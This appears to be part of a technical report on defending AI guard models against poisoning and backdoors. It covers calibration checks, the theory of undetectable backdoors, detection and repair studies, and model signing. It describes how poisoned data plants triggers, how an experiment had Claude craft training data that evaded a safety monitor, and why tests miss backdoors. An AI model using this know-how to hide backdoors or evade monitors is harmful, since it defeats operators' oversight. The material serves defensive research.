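*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can even strengthen an attack. In the main experiment, the researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German words. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if they mentioned Michael, and none if they didn't.

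The longer training does not explain this, because a model trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still never used German. The researchers suggest that a model trained only on poisoned examples cannot learn whether the name or the number task goes with German, since the two always occur together. The clean examples contain the task without the name, which leaves the name as the only distinguishing feature.

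The same pattern appeared with harmful behaviour, though it was weaker. A model trained only on examples of cheating at tasks gave misaligned answers, such as hostile or dangerous ones, 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training set was clean, the rate rose to 15.7%, but only under the instructions that had accompanied the poisoned examples. In a small image classifier, adding clean images raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

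Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models and the image classifier, not guards. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data, and they cite earlier studies in which clean data weakened an attack or made no difference. But a guard's training set consists largely of similar-looking examples of a single task. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a small model on it alone could find nothing wrong and approve the batch, so the test should use the full mixture the guard will learn from.

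#### Screening the examples

Developers also screen training data for harmful content. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this defence at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They asked Claude to produce training examples that would get past an automated monitor similar to the company's own and still teach misaligned behaviour to a small experimental model, and Claude succeeded when given enough attempts.

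The researchers deliberately gave Claude an advantage by letting it practise against the monitor, which is only one of the company's defences. An outside attacker would usually get far fewer tries. Developers can help limit this kind of practice by capping how much one source can submit and by not telling contributors which of their examples the monitor rejected.

### A check with sealed examples

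A sealed test set contains labelled examples that very few people can open and nobody uses to train the guard or choose its threshold. *GuardNet* (2026), a study of small jailbreak detectors, warns that tuning a threshold on the final test set makes the results look better than they are. Moving the threshold raised one of the study's scores from 0.77 to 0.92, so an operator who tunes and tests on the same examples could badly overestimate the guard's performance.

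Suppose an operator collects 20,000 harmless messages, splits them at random into two halves, and seals one half. The operator uses the other half for calibration, setting the threshold so that the guard flags 100 of the 10,000 messages, or 1%. The guard should then flag close to 1% of the sealed half, with a small difference due to chance.

Some of that movement comes from the calibration set. It is only a sample, so a threshold that flags exactly 1% of it will flag slightly more or less than 1% of harmless messages in general. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of this error as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration examples. Its typical size is the square root:

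√(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,002) ≈ 0.10 percentage points

The sealed set is a sample too, which adds a second error of almost the same size:

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000) ≈ 0.10 percentage points

*Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) describes the exact distribution that results from combining the two. For this purpose it is enough to add their squares and take the root:

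√(0.10² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.14 percentage points

This is the standard error of the result. The table shows how an operator might respond to different outcomes.

| Sealed messages flagged | Distance from 1% | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| 112 (1.12%) | 0.9 standard errors above | None, since chance often does this |
| 130 (1.30%) | 2.1 standard errors above | Repeat with fresh messages |
| 160 (1.60%) | 4.3 standard errors above | Investigate |
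| 60 (0.60%) | 2.8 standard errors below | Investigate, since the guard may be missing more |

Chance alone would produce 160 or more flags in only about one test in 10,000. The last row matters as much as the third because a threshold that is too high reduces false positives but lets more harmful messages through.

The check needs large sets of messages. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes, but at a 1% target, only 10 of those would be above the threshold. With 1,000 messages in each half, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points, so a result of 1.6% could easily occur by chance.

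#### Innocent reasons for a bad result

A result of 1.6% warrants investigation but does not prove tampering. The most common innocent explanation is probably that the two sets contain different kinds of messages. In an experiment that involved no tampering, Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated collection of instructions, then ran the detectors on messages that real users had written to chatbots. On one collection of real messages, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. On another, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of messages, depending on the model.

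*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports an even larger gap for a guardrail that compares texts. Its threshold produced no false alarms on 192 calibration examples for either of two models. On new harmless tasks with different wording and formats, the guardrail flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other.

This is why the operator in the example splits one collection at random. An investigation can start by confirming that the split was random and that both halves went through the same revision of the guard, with the same template and library. If so, someone should read the highest-scoring calibration messages and check their labels. Only about a hundred matter, so this takes an hour or two.

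If someone corrupted the collection before the operator split it at random, both halves contain the same kind of bad examples. With 40 mislabelled messages in each half, the false-positive rate on the sealed half would be close to 1%, and the check would find nothing. A second sealed set from a different source, labelled by different people, can help reveal the corruption. Its false-positive rate may differ from 1% for reasons other than tampering, so the operator should compare it with earlier results on the same set.

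#### What the check cannot find

The sealed messages discussed so far are all harmless. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) notes that controlling false positives does not by itself limit the share of unsafe inputs a detector misses. Poisoned training data could lower the scores of harmful messages only, and the guard would still flag 1% of harmless ones. The operator therefore needs sealed harmful messages as well. If a guard normally catches 94% of harmful messages, a test on 1,000 of them has a standard error of about 0.75 points, so a fall to 91% would be noticeable.

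Both tests count errors across a whole set, so they can detect a general shift, which changes the verdicts on many messages. A fault confined to rare inputs barely affects the total. Suppose poisoned training data makes the guard flag every harmless message about one subject, and one message in 5,000 is about that subject. The sealed set contains about two such messages, so the guard flags roughly 102 instead of 100.

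Separate tests for important subjects can reveal this kind of fault, for example if a guard that should flag about 5 of 500 harmless questions about contract law flags nearly all of them. This works only for subjects the operator thinks to test. A backdoor triggered only by an unusual phrase will go undetected if no sealed message contains that phrase, because the guard's results will be the same as a clean guard's.

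### Controls on the data

An operator who downloads a guard model usually cannot inspect all of its training data and has to rely on the maker for most controls on training. But the operator can collect and protect the calibration data.

The developer should record where each example came from, who or what labelled it, and any later change to the label. If a source turns out to be unreliable, the developer can then find everything that came from it. This matters for guards such as NVIDIA's, where other companies' models helped to label the training data. The operator should also save a hash of the calibration set alongside the threshold. Anyone can then recalculate the threshold with the same guard and data, and a different result means that something has changed.

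Restricting write access prevents some tampering and makes the rest easier to trace. Training and calibration jobs only need to read the data. A second person should approve any edit, and whoever edits the calibration data should not be able to approve the resulting threshold alone. The sealed set should be kept in separate storage under a different account. Otherwise, an intruder could alter both sets so that they agree.

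A sealed set also becomes less reliable each time a developer sees the results and adjusts the guard in response, because the guard then fits those particular examples a little better. Reporting only the totals, tracking how often anyone uses the set, and regularly replacing some of the examples all help.

**Review of outside contributions.** Newly caught jailbreaks and other outside examples should stay in a separate area until someone has reviewed them. A second person can label each one without seeing the first label. The developer can then train the guard on the full mixture with and without the new batch, and compare verdicts on sealed messages. If a batch of jailbreaks makes the guard flag more harmless questions about an ordinary subject, the batch needs further review. These checks delay the response to a new attack, but a temporary rule at the gateway that blocks the known wording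 can provide partial protection in the meantime.

Rewriting the training examples is another possible defence. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rewrite every example before fine-tuning, using known harmless texts as a guide. This cut the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7% across five attacks and four general language models. The method suits a guard less well because it is meant to turn harmful text into harmless text, and a guard has to see harmful text to learn what to flag. A developer could perhaps rewrite only the harmless examples, but Halloran and Bhatt did not test that.

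In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) treat poisoned training data and poisoned calibration data as separate threats and offer a defence against each. For training, they divide the data into parts, train a separate classifier on each part, and let the classifiers vote, so that one bad example can influence only one vote. For calibration, they divide the data in the same way and combine the results by majority. They tested both methods on image classifiers.

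Training several guards would take a lot of computation, but a simple version of the calibration method takes very little. The operator divides the 10,000 harmless examples into five parts, calculates a threshold from each, and uses the middle one. If only one or two parts contain corrupted examples, the middle threshold must fall within the range of the thresholds from the clean parts. Each part has only 2,000 examples, so the five thresholds will differ somewhat by chance. If one is far from the others, the operator can read the 2,000 examples in that part first. The method does not help when the corrupted examples are spread across most of the parts.

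## Backdoored detectors and the limits of testing

A backdoored detector is a guard model that agrees with an uncompromised guard on nearly all messages but returns the verdict an attacker wants when a message meets a secret condition the attacker chose, called the trigger. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data or editing the weights directly. The usual harm is a false negative, which the operator's tests may not reveal.

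### What counts as a backdoor

Let h(x) be an honest guard's verdict on a message x, and g(x) the backdoored guard's verdict. Then:

- g(x) = h(x) for nearly all messages without the trigger
- g(x) = the attacker's verdict for nearly all messages with the trigger

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) counts a backdoor as successful only if the model reacts to the trigger and behaves normally without it. The second condition excludes a guard that passes every message, including those with the trigger. Such a guard is simply broken, and any test would show it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adds a secret key to the definition. With the key, the attacker can turn any input into a very similar one that gets the opposite verdict.

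Other faults can also make a guard pass harmful messages:

| Fault | Cause | Messages affected | How a tester can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak detector | Too little training data, or too small a model | Many, on all subjects | An ordinary test shows a low detection rate |
| Biased detector | Unbalanced examples or labels | Those on one subject or in one dialect | A separate test on that subject or dialect |
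| Crafted input | A user finds wording that fools an unaltered guard | Those with such wording | Anyone can search for such wording |
| Backdoor | Someone altered the guard or its training data | Those with the trigger | The tester needs the trigger, or evidence from inside the model |

Crafted inputs are the hardest to tell apart from backdoors, because in both cases the operator sees only a harmful message that got through. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone may discover a crafted input, whereas only someone with the key can use their backdoors. An attacker could even add a backdoor to a model whose training method would otherwise have left no crafted inputs to find. The usual response to a crafted input is to retrain the guard on similar examples, but after a backdoor the operator should replace the guard and find out who could have altered it.

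Backdoors in experiments are less precise than the definition implies. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted triggers in a Llama 2 chat model and tested altered versions of them. The altered triggers got the model to answer between 30% and 70% of harmful requests, compared with about two-thirds for the originals. A tester may therefore not need the exact trigger, though even an approximate one can be very hard to guess.

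### Why ordinary tests miss it

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a small guard model from the Llama family by corrupting 10% of its training data. Its accuracy on ordinary messages was 92.72% before and 92.74% after, so an operator who checked only that figure would have seen no sign of the backdoor. On unsafe messages with the trigger, the share it labelled safe rose from 45% to 83%. The backdoor accounts for only 38 of those 83 percentage points, because the guard was already poor at these messages.

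More testing helps less than one might expect. Suppose that a fraction q of the messages available for testing contains the trigger. A random message lacks it with probability 1 − q, and n independent messages all lack it with probability (1 − q)^n. The probability that the test includes at least one trigger is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is one in a billion and n is one million, this is about 0.1%. The table gives the probability for other values.

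| Share of messages with the trigger | 10,000 test messages | 1 million test messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001% | 0.1% |

The operator would need to test about 3 billion messages to have a 95% chance of including a one-in-a-billion trigger. At 1,000 messages a second, that test would take 35 days. The attacker can also choose a much rarer trigger.

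Even a test that includes the trigger may not reveal the backdoor. If the trigger is in a harmless message, the guard returns "safe", which is correct. If it is in a harmful message, the result looks like any other miss. A guard that catches 94% of harmful messages misses about 60,000 in every million without any backdoor, so testers are unlikely to notice one more.

A test measures only how the guard performs on messages like those in the test set. The trigger is rare in those messages, but an attacker can put it in every message they send. The guard can therefore have a detection rate of 94% in tests and close to zero against that attacker.

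Two other experiments show how narrow the change in behaviour can be. Huang and colleagues poisoned a copy of Llama Guard 4 to flag harmless exam questions in one format, and it treated other formats almost normally. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 0.0002% of the numbers in Phi-2, a small general-purpose model, so that a trigger made it produce a chosen word. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's top-ranked next token matched the original's at every position.

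Eight prompts is a very small test. Phi-2 was also the exception, since five other altered models in the same comparison drifted further from their originals, and one became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Ordinary tests can therefore catch a clumsy attacker, but passing them is only weak evidence that a careful attacker hasn't tampered with the model.

### What theory says about undetectable backdoors

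Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a better test could solve this problem. They considered a company that pays an outside firm to train a classifier and then checks the result. They proved that in some circumstances no practical check can find a backdoor, where "practical" means that the time needed does not grow explosively with the size of the problem.

One proof shows that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier and hide it from testers with black-box access, who can send inputs and read the verdicts but cannot look inside the model. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures are possible, meaning signatures that only the holder of a secret key can produce but everyone can check. A tester without the key cannot find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the tester produce new ones,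 so the operator cannot stop the attacker by blocking each triggered message after it appears.

This result applies to every classifier, including guards. The backdoor is not hidden from someone who inspects the model's weights and structure, who might notice something unusual but still couldn't activate it. An operator who has downloaded a guard can inspect it this way, but a customer of a hosted moderation service can't, so the black-box result applies in full to the customer.

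Another proof covers testers with white-box access, who have all the weights and the training data. It shows that a trainer can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data, tamper only with the random numbers, and still produce a backdoored model that no practical test can distinguish from an honestly trained one. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on such problems to protect data against future quantum computers.

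The white-box proof is much narrower. It applies to a simple kind of model with one hidden layer, and a similar proof, based on a different assumption, applies to another such model. The language models behind most guards have dozens of layers, and developers train all of them instead of leaving one layer random. These white-box backdoors are also easy to copy. Anyone, including a defender, who has seen a single triggered input can make others. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be both invisible in the weights and impossible to copy.

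Later work came closer to real language models. Kaneko cites a 2024 paper by Draguns and colleagues, who built backdoors into transformers, the architecture nearly all language models use. They designed the backdoors so that a tester cannot activate them even with full access to the weights. This is weaker than being undetectable, because the tester may still notice that someone has altered the model.

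No set of test messages, however large, can therefore show that a guard from an untrusted source is free of backdoors. Some backdoors may still be detectable, and there is no evidence here that anyone has planted an undetectable one in a guard.

#### Backdoors that come only from poisoned labels

An attacker who can only contribute training examples is weaker than one who controls the weights. Kaneko proved in October 2026 that if the model learns the trigger only from the labels of poisoned examples, cryptography cannot protect the trigger from a defender who has similar examples.

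If an attacker can teach a model to recognise the trigger by training it on labelled examples, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can use the same procedure to train a model that recognises it too. If the trigger is too complex to learn from examples, neither the attacker nor the defender can train a model to recognise it this way.

Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret condition was learnable, the attacker's models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the condition was chosen to be unlearnable, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. In that case, the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but could not apply the condition to new ones.

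The defender needs examples of the trigger, but in practice an operator who has never noticed an attack has none. Kaneko tried to produce them with an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. For simple triggers, this worked as well as having the true labels. More complex triggers required more examples, and most runs failed at the highest complexity tested.

The proof is therefore most useful after an incident, when the operator's logs may contain messages that got past the guard. It does not protect against a malicious publisher, who can edit the weights directly.

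### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains that a defender might remove a backdoor that is impossible to detect, much as people wash their hands without first checking for germs.

They start from an older method for getting correct answers from an unreliable program. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, which means that it keeps only the last two digits, and someone has made it give a wrong answer for 17 + 25. The user can avoid that question by picking a random number, such as 60, and asking three others:

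17 + 60 = 77

25 − 60 = 65 (−35, plus 100)

77 + 65 = 42 (142, without the hundred)

The result, 42, is correct, and the program never received the question that the attacker had corrupted. If the program is wrong on a random 15% of questions, all three answers will be right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common result, which is very likely to be right. The user never needs to know which questions have wrong answers.

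Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods work for some machine-learning tasks. These methods need only black-box access to the suspect model, and they assume only things about it that the user can check, such as its average accuracy. But they require the true answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern. The answers must be close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees.

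Harmfulness does not follow any known pattern of this kind, so there is no obvious way to replace a threatening message with several random ones and combine their verdicts into a verdict on the original. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models in the future, so guard operators cannot use them yet.

A simpler defence from the 2022 paper is to average the detector's verdicts over many slightly altered copies of an input. This can neutralise a backdoor if the alterations are larger than the change the attacker makes to activate it. An attacker who knows how large the alterations are can plan for them. The method is also difficult to apply to text, because changing enough words to destroy an unknown trigger may change the message's meaning.

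### Experiments in detection and repair

Other methods lack proofs but have done well in experiments. Tanveer built a scanner that looks for unusual weights and internal activity, tries likely triggers, and examines the model's answers. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) monitors a model while it runs and raises an alarm if the model assigns suspiciously high confidence to a long stretch of its output. Li and colleagues search for inputs that act as triggers, then weaken the neurons that respond to them. Tong and colleagues tried to repair backdoored models either by averaging the weights of two models or by training the backdoored model further on clean data.

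| Study | Models tested | Backdoors found or removed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanveer | 22 language model files, 5 of them backdoored | 4 of 5 labelled "backdoored" | No clean model labelled "backdoored", but all 17 labelled "suspicious" |
| Wang and colleagues | Three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 94% to 99.8% of attacks detected, on average for each model and dataset | 1.4% to 18.6%, on the same basis |
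| Li and colleagues | Five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | Average attack success cut from 65% to about 3% | Not reported |
| Tong and colleagues | One 7-billion-parameter model that scores answers | Attack success cut from 94% to 0% by averaging, or to 6% by further training | Not reported |

#### A scanner that trusted nothing

Tanveer's scanner, published in November 2026, labels a model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored", and the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. An operator who rejected only models labelled "backdoored" would have let one backdoored model through, but accepting only those labelled "clean" would have left no model to use.

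The scanner may also do worse on new models, because Tanveer refined its rules on some of the files used to test it. Even without that problem, 17 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner with a true rate of 16% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 17 clean models.

The scanner would probably do worse on a guard. The scanner gives its strongest label when a model's answer contains something like a command or a request to use a tool. A backdoored guard would just answer "safe", which contains nothing for the scanner to detect.

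When a trusted original is available, the scanner can also compare the two sets of weights. This made the tampering in Phi-2 easy to see, even though the model's behaviour had barely changed. But it also flagged a model that had undergone only harmless fine-tuning. The largest change in that model was 14.1 on the study's scale, compared with 14.6 in a model that had learned a backdoor through the same kind of training. The comparison can therefore show where weights changed, but not why. For a guard that should be identical to the original, comparing hashes is quicker.

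#### Watching a running model

Wang and colleagues' monitor relies on a side effect of planting a backdoor. A model trained thousands of times on the attacker's chosen sentence tends to reproduce it with near-certainty. The monitor raises an alarm when the model assigns a probability above 99% to each of more than ten consecutive tokens. It adds almost no delay, with answers taking an average of 5.44 seconds with the monitor and 5.42 without it.

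A guard that gives a one-word verdict never produces ten tokens, so this monitor could not raise an alarm. Lowering the limit to one token would not help, because guards are often very confident in their ordinary verdicts too. The method might suit a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, but Wang and colleagues tested it only on general chat models.

False alarm rates also varied widely. The highest average, 18.6%, came from a Qwen model on a set of common-sense questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on similar questions and was therefore unusually confident in its answers.

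#### Repairing the weights

Li and colleagues got the best repair results across several models. They adjusted about 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance. On a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, the attack success rate fell from 57% to 7%.

The triggers the search found were mostly gibberish and did not resemble the real ones. Weakening the neurons that responded to the gibberish still disabled the real triggers. A defender may therefore be able to repair a model without learning which triggers the attacker chose.

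The same search is less useful for deciding whether a model has a backdoor. Strange strings of characters can also fool unaltered models, so finding one doesn't prove that somebody tampered with the model. Li and colleagues report results for models they knew to be backdoored, and these results don't show how often the search would make a clean model look suspicious.

The experiment counted an answer as harmful only if both Llama Guard 3 and a second classifier flagged it. Researchers thus use guards to measure whether a repair has worked, so a faulty guard could make a failed repair look successful.

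Tong and colleagues tested a scoring model, which is closer to a guard than a chat model is, and found that averaging worked best. Averaging also raised the model's agreement with a trusted model's scores from 45% to 54%, whereas further training lowered it to 35%. These percentages come from 80 questions, so small differences could be due to chance. The merging that produced Shieldstral might likewise have weakened a backdoor present in only one of its source models, but these experiments do not test that.

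#### Little evidence on guards

Most research on guard models describes attacks, such as those by Tong and colleagues and Huang and colleagues. None of the detection and repair results in the table comes from tests on a guard model.

Results from chat models may not apply to guards. A repair that leaves a chat model fluent could still shift a guard's scores enough to move many borderline messages across the threshold. An operator who repairs a guard should therefore test it like any other new revision. Replacing the suspect guard is simpler and safer if a trustworthy copy or another guard is available.

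### Backdoors inherited from a base model

A backdoor in a base model could reach every guard model built on it. Whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning seems to depend on the model and on how the attacker planted it.

Li and colleagues included ordinary safety fine-tuning among the defences they compared with their own. Its effect varied widely:

| Model | Attack success before | After safety fine-tuning |
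|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 3% |

The fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoors in three models, but in the two Llama models they still worked more than half the time. Compressing the weights was even less reliable, leaving an average attack success rate of 52% across the five models. An operator should therefore not expect a compressed copy of a guard to be safer than the original.

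An attacker who expects fine-tuning can prepare for it. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) cites a technique that makes a backdoor persist through later training. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger. The base model could then pass every test and start to misbehave only after a developer fine-tuned it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can rebuild any neural network so that standard training leaves it unchanged. A developer would probably notice this extreme case, because the model would not learn the new task.

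There are also reasons to think some backdoors would not survive. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Guards also tend to be small, and Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors persisted most strongly in the largest models.

A backdoor that survives threatens a guard only if it also affects the guard's new task. A backdoor that makes a chat model insert a web link may do nothing in a model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe", but one that disables a chat model's refusals is more worrying. In the models that Li and colleagues examined, adding the trigger made the internal signals for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one. A guard built on such a model might use the same signals to reach its verdict, in which case it would label the harmful request "safe".

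This remains a plausible guess, because none of these studies built a guard on a backdoored base model and checked its verdicts. The risk is probably greatest when a developer builds a guard on another guard, as Astroware did with Qwen3Guard, because the task is almost the same, so the new training has less to change.

Developers can reduce the risk by choosing a base model from a source they trust and recording its exact revision. If someone later reports a backdoor in that revision, the developers will know which of their guards to replace. They should not assume that their own fine-tuning has removed a backdoor, since they can't check for a trigger they don't know.

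### Adding a second guard

An operator who cannot rule out a backdoor in one guard can add a second and block any message that either one flags. This helps less if the two guards tend to miss the same messages.

Suppose each guard misses 5% of harmful messages. If their failures are independent, both miss the same message 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If they fail on exactly the same messages, the pair misses 5%, and the second guard adds nothing. Between these extremes, the shared miss rate depends on the correlation r between the two guards' failures:

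shared miss rate = 0.05² + r × 0.05 × 0.95

With a correlation of 0.3, the pair misses about 1.7%, nearly seven times the rate for independent guards. Any pair is likely to have some correlation, because messages in rare languages or with well-hidden meanings are difficult for most guards.

These figures are for ordinary harmful messages. A backdoored guard misses nearly every message that contains its trigger, so detection then depends on the other guard.

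| Messages | Relationship between the guards | Harmful messages that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Independent failures | 0.25% |
| Ordinary | Correlation of 0.3 | 1.7% |
| Ordinary | Identical failures | 5% |
| With the trigger | Only one guard has the backdoor | About 5% |
| With the trigger | Both have the same backdoor | Nearly 100% |

A clean second guard cuts the success rate of a backdoor attack from nearly 100% to about 5%, assuming the trigger doesn't also confuse that guard. The backdoored first guard contributes nothing, so the rate doesn't fall to 0.25%.

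Two guards with the same base model are more likely to fail together, and could inherit the same backdoor. A guard's name and publisher do not always reveal its base. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compares four public guards and describes the origins of three: Aegis 2.0 comes from a Llama model, MD-Judge from a Mistral model and ShieldGemma 2 from a Gemma model. The fourth, Llama Guard 3, also belongs to the Llama family. An operator who already uses Llama Guard 3 would therefore get more independence by adding MD-Judge or ShieldGemma 2 than by adding Aegis 2.0. Even guards with different bases may not be independent, since their developers may have trained them on the same public examples.

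The operator can measure the overlap by running both guards on the same 1,000 harmful messages. If each misses 50, independent guards would both miss only two or three. If both miss 20, the pair misses 2% of the messages, eight times the rate expected from independent guards. This test measures ordinary failures and, like any other test, is unlikely to include a backdoor's secret trigger.

A second guard also lets the operator save for review any message that one guard passes and the other flags. Most of these disagreements will not involve a backdoor. If each guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and their errors are independent, they will disagree on nearly 2,000 of every 100,000 harmless requests. Reviewers can start with patterns, such as an account whose messages one guard repeatedly passes and the other flags. If those messages share a trigger, they are also the labelled examples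 that Kaneko's defender needs.

Adding a second guard increases false positives and maintenance. If the operator blocks whatever either guard flags, two guards with a false-positive rate of 1% each will refuse about 2% of harmless messages. Blocking only messages that both guards flag would avoid this, but then a backdoor in either guard would be enough to let a harmful message through. A second guard also adds another repository, possibly another library, and another program that receives users' messages. It should run in its own isolated process so that code hidden in one guard cannot alter the other.

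Placing the guards at different points can also provide some independence. An attacker who writes the prompt controls everything an input guard reads but only partly controls the main model's answer, so an output guard that reads only the answer may never receive the trigger. Many output guards lose this advantage because they also read the prompt to judge the answer in context.

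## Provenance records and model signing

An operator who suspects a backdoor in a guard model needs to find out who could have put it there. A provenance record lists who made the model, what they made it from, and how. Model signing uses a cryptographic signature to tie the model's files to an identity, so anyone who checks the signature can detect later changes to the files or a false claim about who signed them.

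### Signed claims

CoSAI recommends that producers publish signed claims about their models, and it distinguishes three kinds.

| Kind of claim | What the signer vouches for | Example for a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The model's files have these hashes | These five files are version 2 of the guard |
| Provenance | A stated process made the model from stated inputs | The publisher trained the guard from a named base model on a named dataset |
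| Property | The model has a stated property | The guard caught 940 of 1,000 harmful messages in a named test set |

A signature proves who made a claim and that nobody has altered it since, but the claim may be wrong. For example, a publisher can sign a test score it got by tuning the guard on the test messages. Some claims are much easier to check than others. Recomputing hashes takes seconds, and repeating a test might take a day if the test messages are public, but few operators could repeat the training.

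CoSAI leaves consumers to decide whether they trust a signer before they check the signature. If a claim turns out to be false, the consumer can trust that signer less in future. This gives an established company a reason to be careful about what it signs, but not an attacker with a throwaway account.

### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a common format, OpenSSF Model Signing, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. In its basic form it uses a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce signatures. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to make one. The publisher does the first three steps and the operator the rest:

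1. Compute a hash of every file in the model.
2. List the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. Sign the manifest with the private key, and save the manifest and signature together in a separate file beside the model.
4. Check that the signature fits the manifest and comes from the expected publisher.
5. Recompute the hash of every file on disk.
6. Compare the hashes with the manifest, and refuse to load the guard if any of them differs.

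Because the signature is in a separate file, a publisher can sign a model in any format without altering it. Users can also verify files downloaded from any source, including a mirror.

Suppose a guard model has five files, and somebody changes one byte of the tokenizer after the publisher has signed them all. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash on the operator's disk |
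|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | 7c1e90ab | 7c1e90ab |
| `config.json` | 03fd6a52 | 03fd6a52 |
| `tokenizer.json` | b84417ce | 5a90e3f1 |
| `tokenizer_config.json` | e1276d08 | e1276d08 |
| `chat_template.jinja` | 9f5b3c64 | 9f5b3c64 |

Four hashes match, but the whole check fails, so the operator should not load the guard. An operator who had checked only the weights would have missed the problem. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with a real model. Red Hat signed one of IBM's Granite models and then deleted the model's configuration file, and the check failed with the error "Signature mismatch".

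Someone who wants to hide the changed tokenizer could also edit the manifest, with these results:

| What the person changes | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| The tokenizer | Its hash doesn't match the manifest |
| The tokenizer and its hash in the manifest | The publisher's signature doesn't fit the manifest |
| Both, and then signs the new manifest with another key | The signature is valid, but the signer is not the publisher |

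Only the identity check detects the change in the last row. An operator who checks that a model's signature is valid, but not who signed it, would accept the altered guard.

A single signature over the whole list of a model's files is safer than a separate signature for each file. Red Hat points out that users can mix separately signed files that don't belong together. A guard could then load an old tokenizer with new weights, and each file would still pass its own signature check.

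Signing only the weights leaves a model's templates and settings unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign only some files and treat templates and settings as text that anyone may edit later. Signing the whole bundle, and checking it when the model runs, prevents the attack that the paper studies. The check should also reject files that the manifest doesn't list. Otherwise, someone could leave the original files intact and add a new one that contains code.

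#### The threshold and the policy text

Besides the five files, the guard's verdicts depend on the threshold and the policy text. A change to either one can reverse a verdict while every file in the repository still matches its hash.

The publisher cannot sign settings that the operator chooses, so the operator can write the threshold and policy into two small files, make a second manifest that covers all seven files, and sign it with its own key. A third file could list the exact software package versions. The publisher's signature then shows where the guard came from, and the operator's shows that this combination of model and settings is the one it tested.

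The second signature is useful only if the person who can edit the threshold cannot also sign the manifest alone. The server should check this signature every time it loads the settings, because a colleague may change a threshold months after the last model update.

### Long-lived keys and Sigstore

Publishers have traditionally signed packages with one private key that they keep for years. Steindler's *Securing Packages in npm, Homebrew, PyPI, Maven Central, and RubyGems* lists the difficulties: keeping the private key safe, getting the public key to users, and replacing both when necessary. PyPI (2024) reviewed the old signatures that package authors had uploaded and found many that neither the index nor its users could verify. It now checks the newer kind, called attestations, at upload and rejects any that fail.

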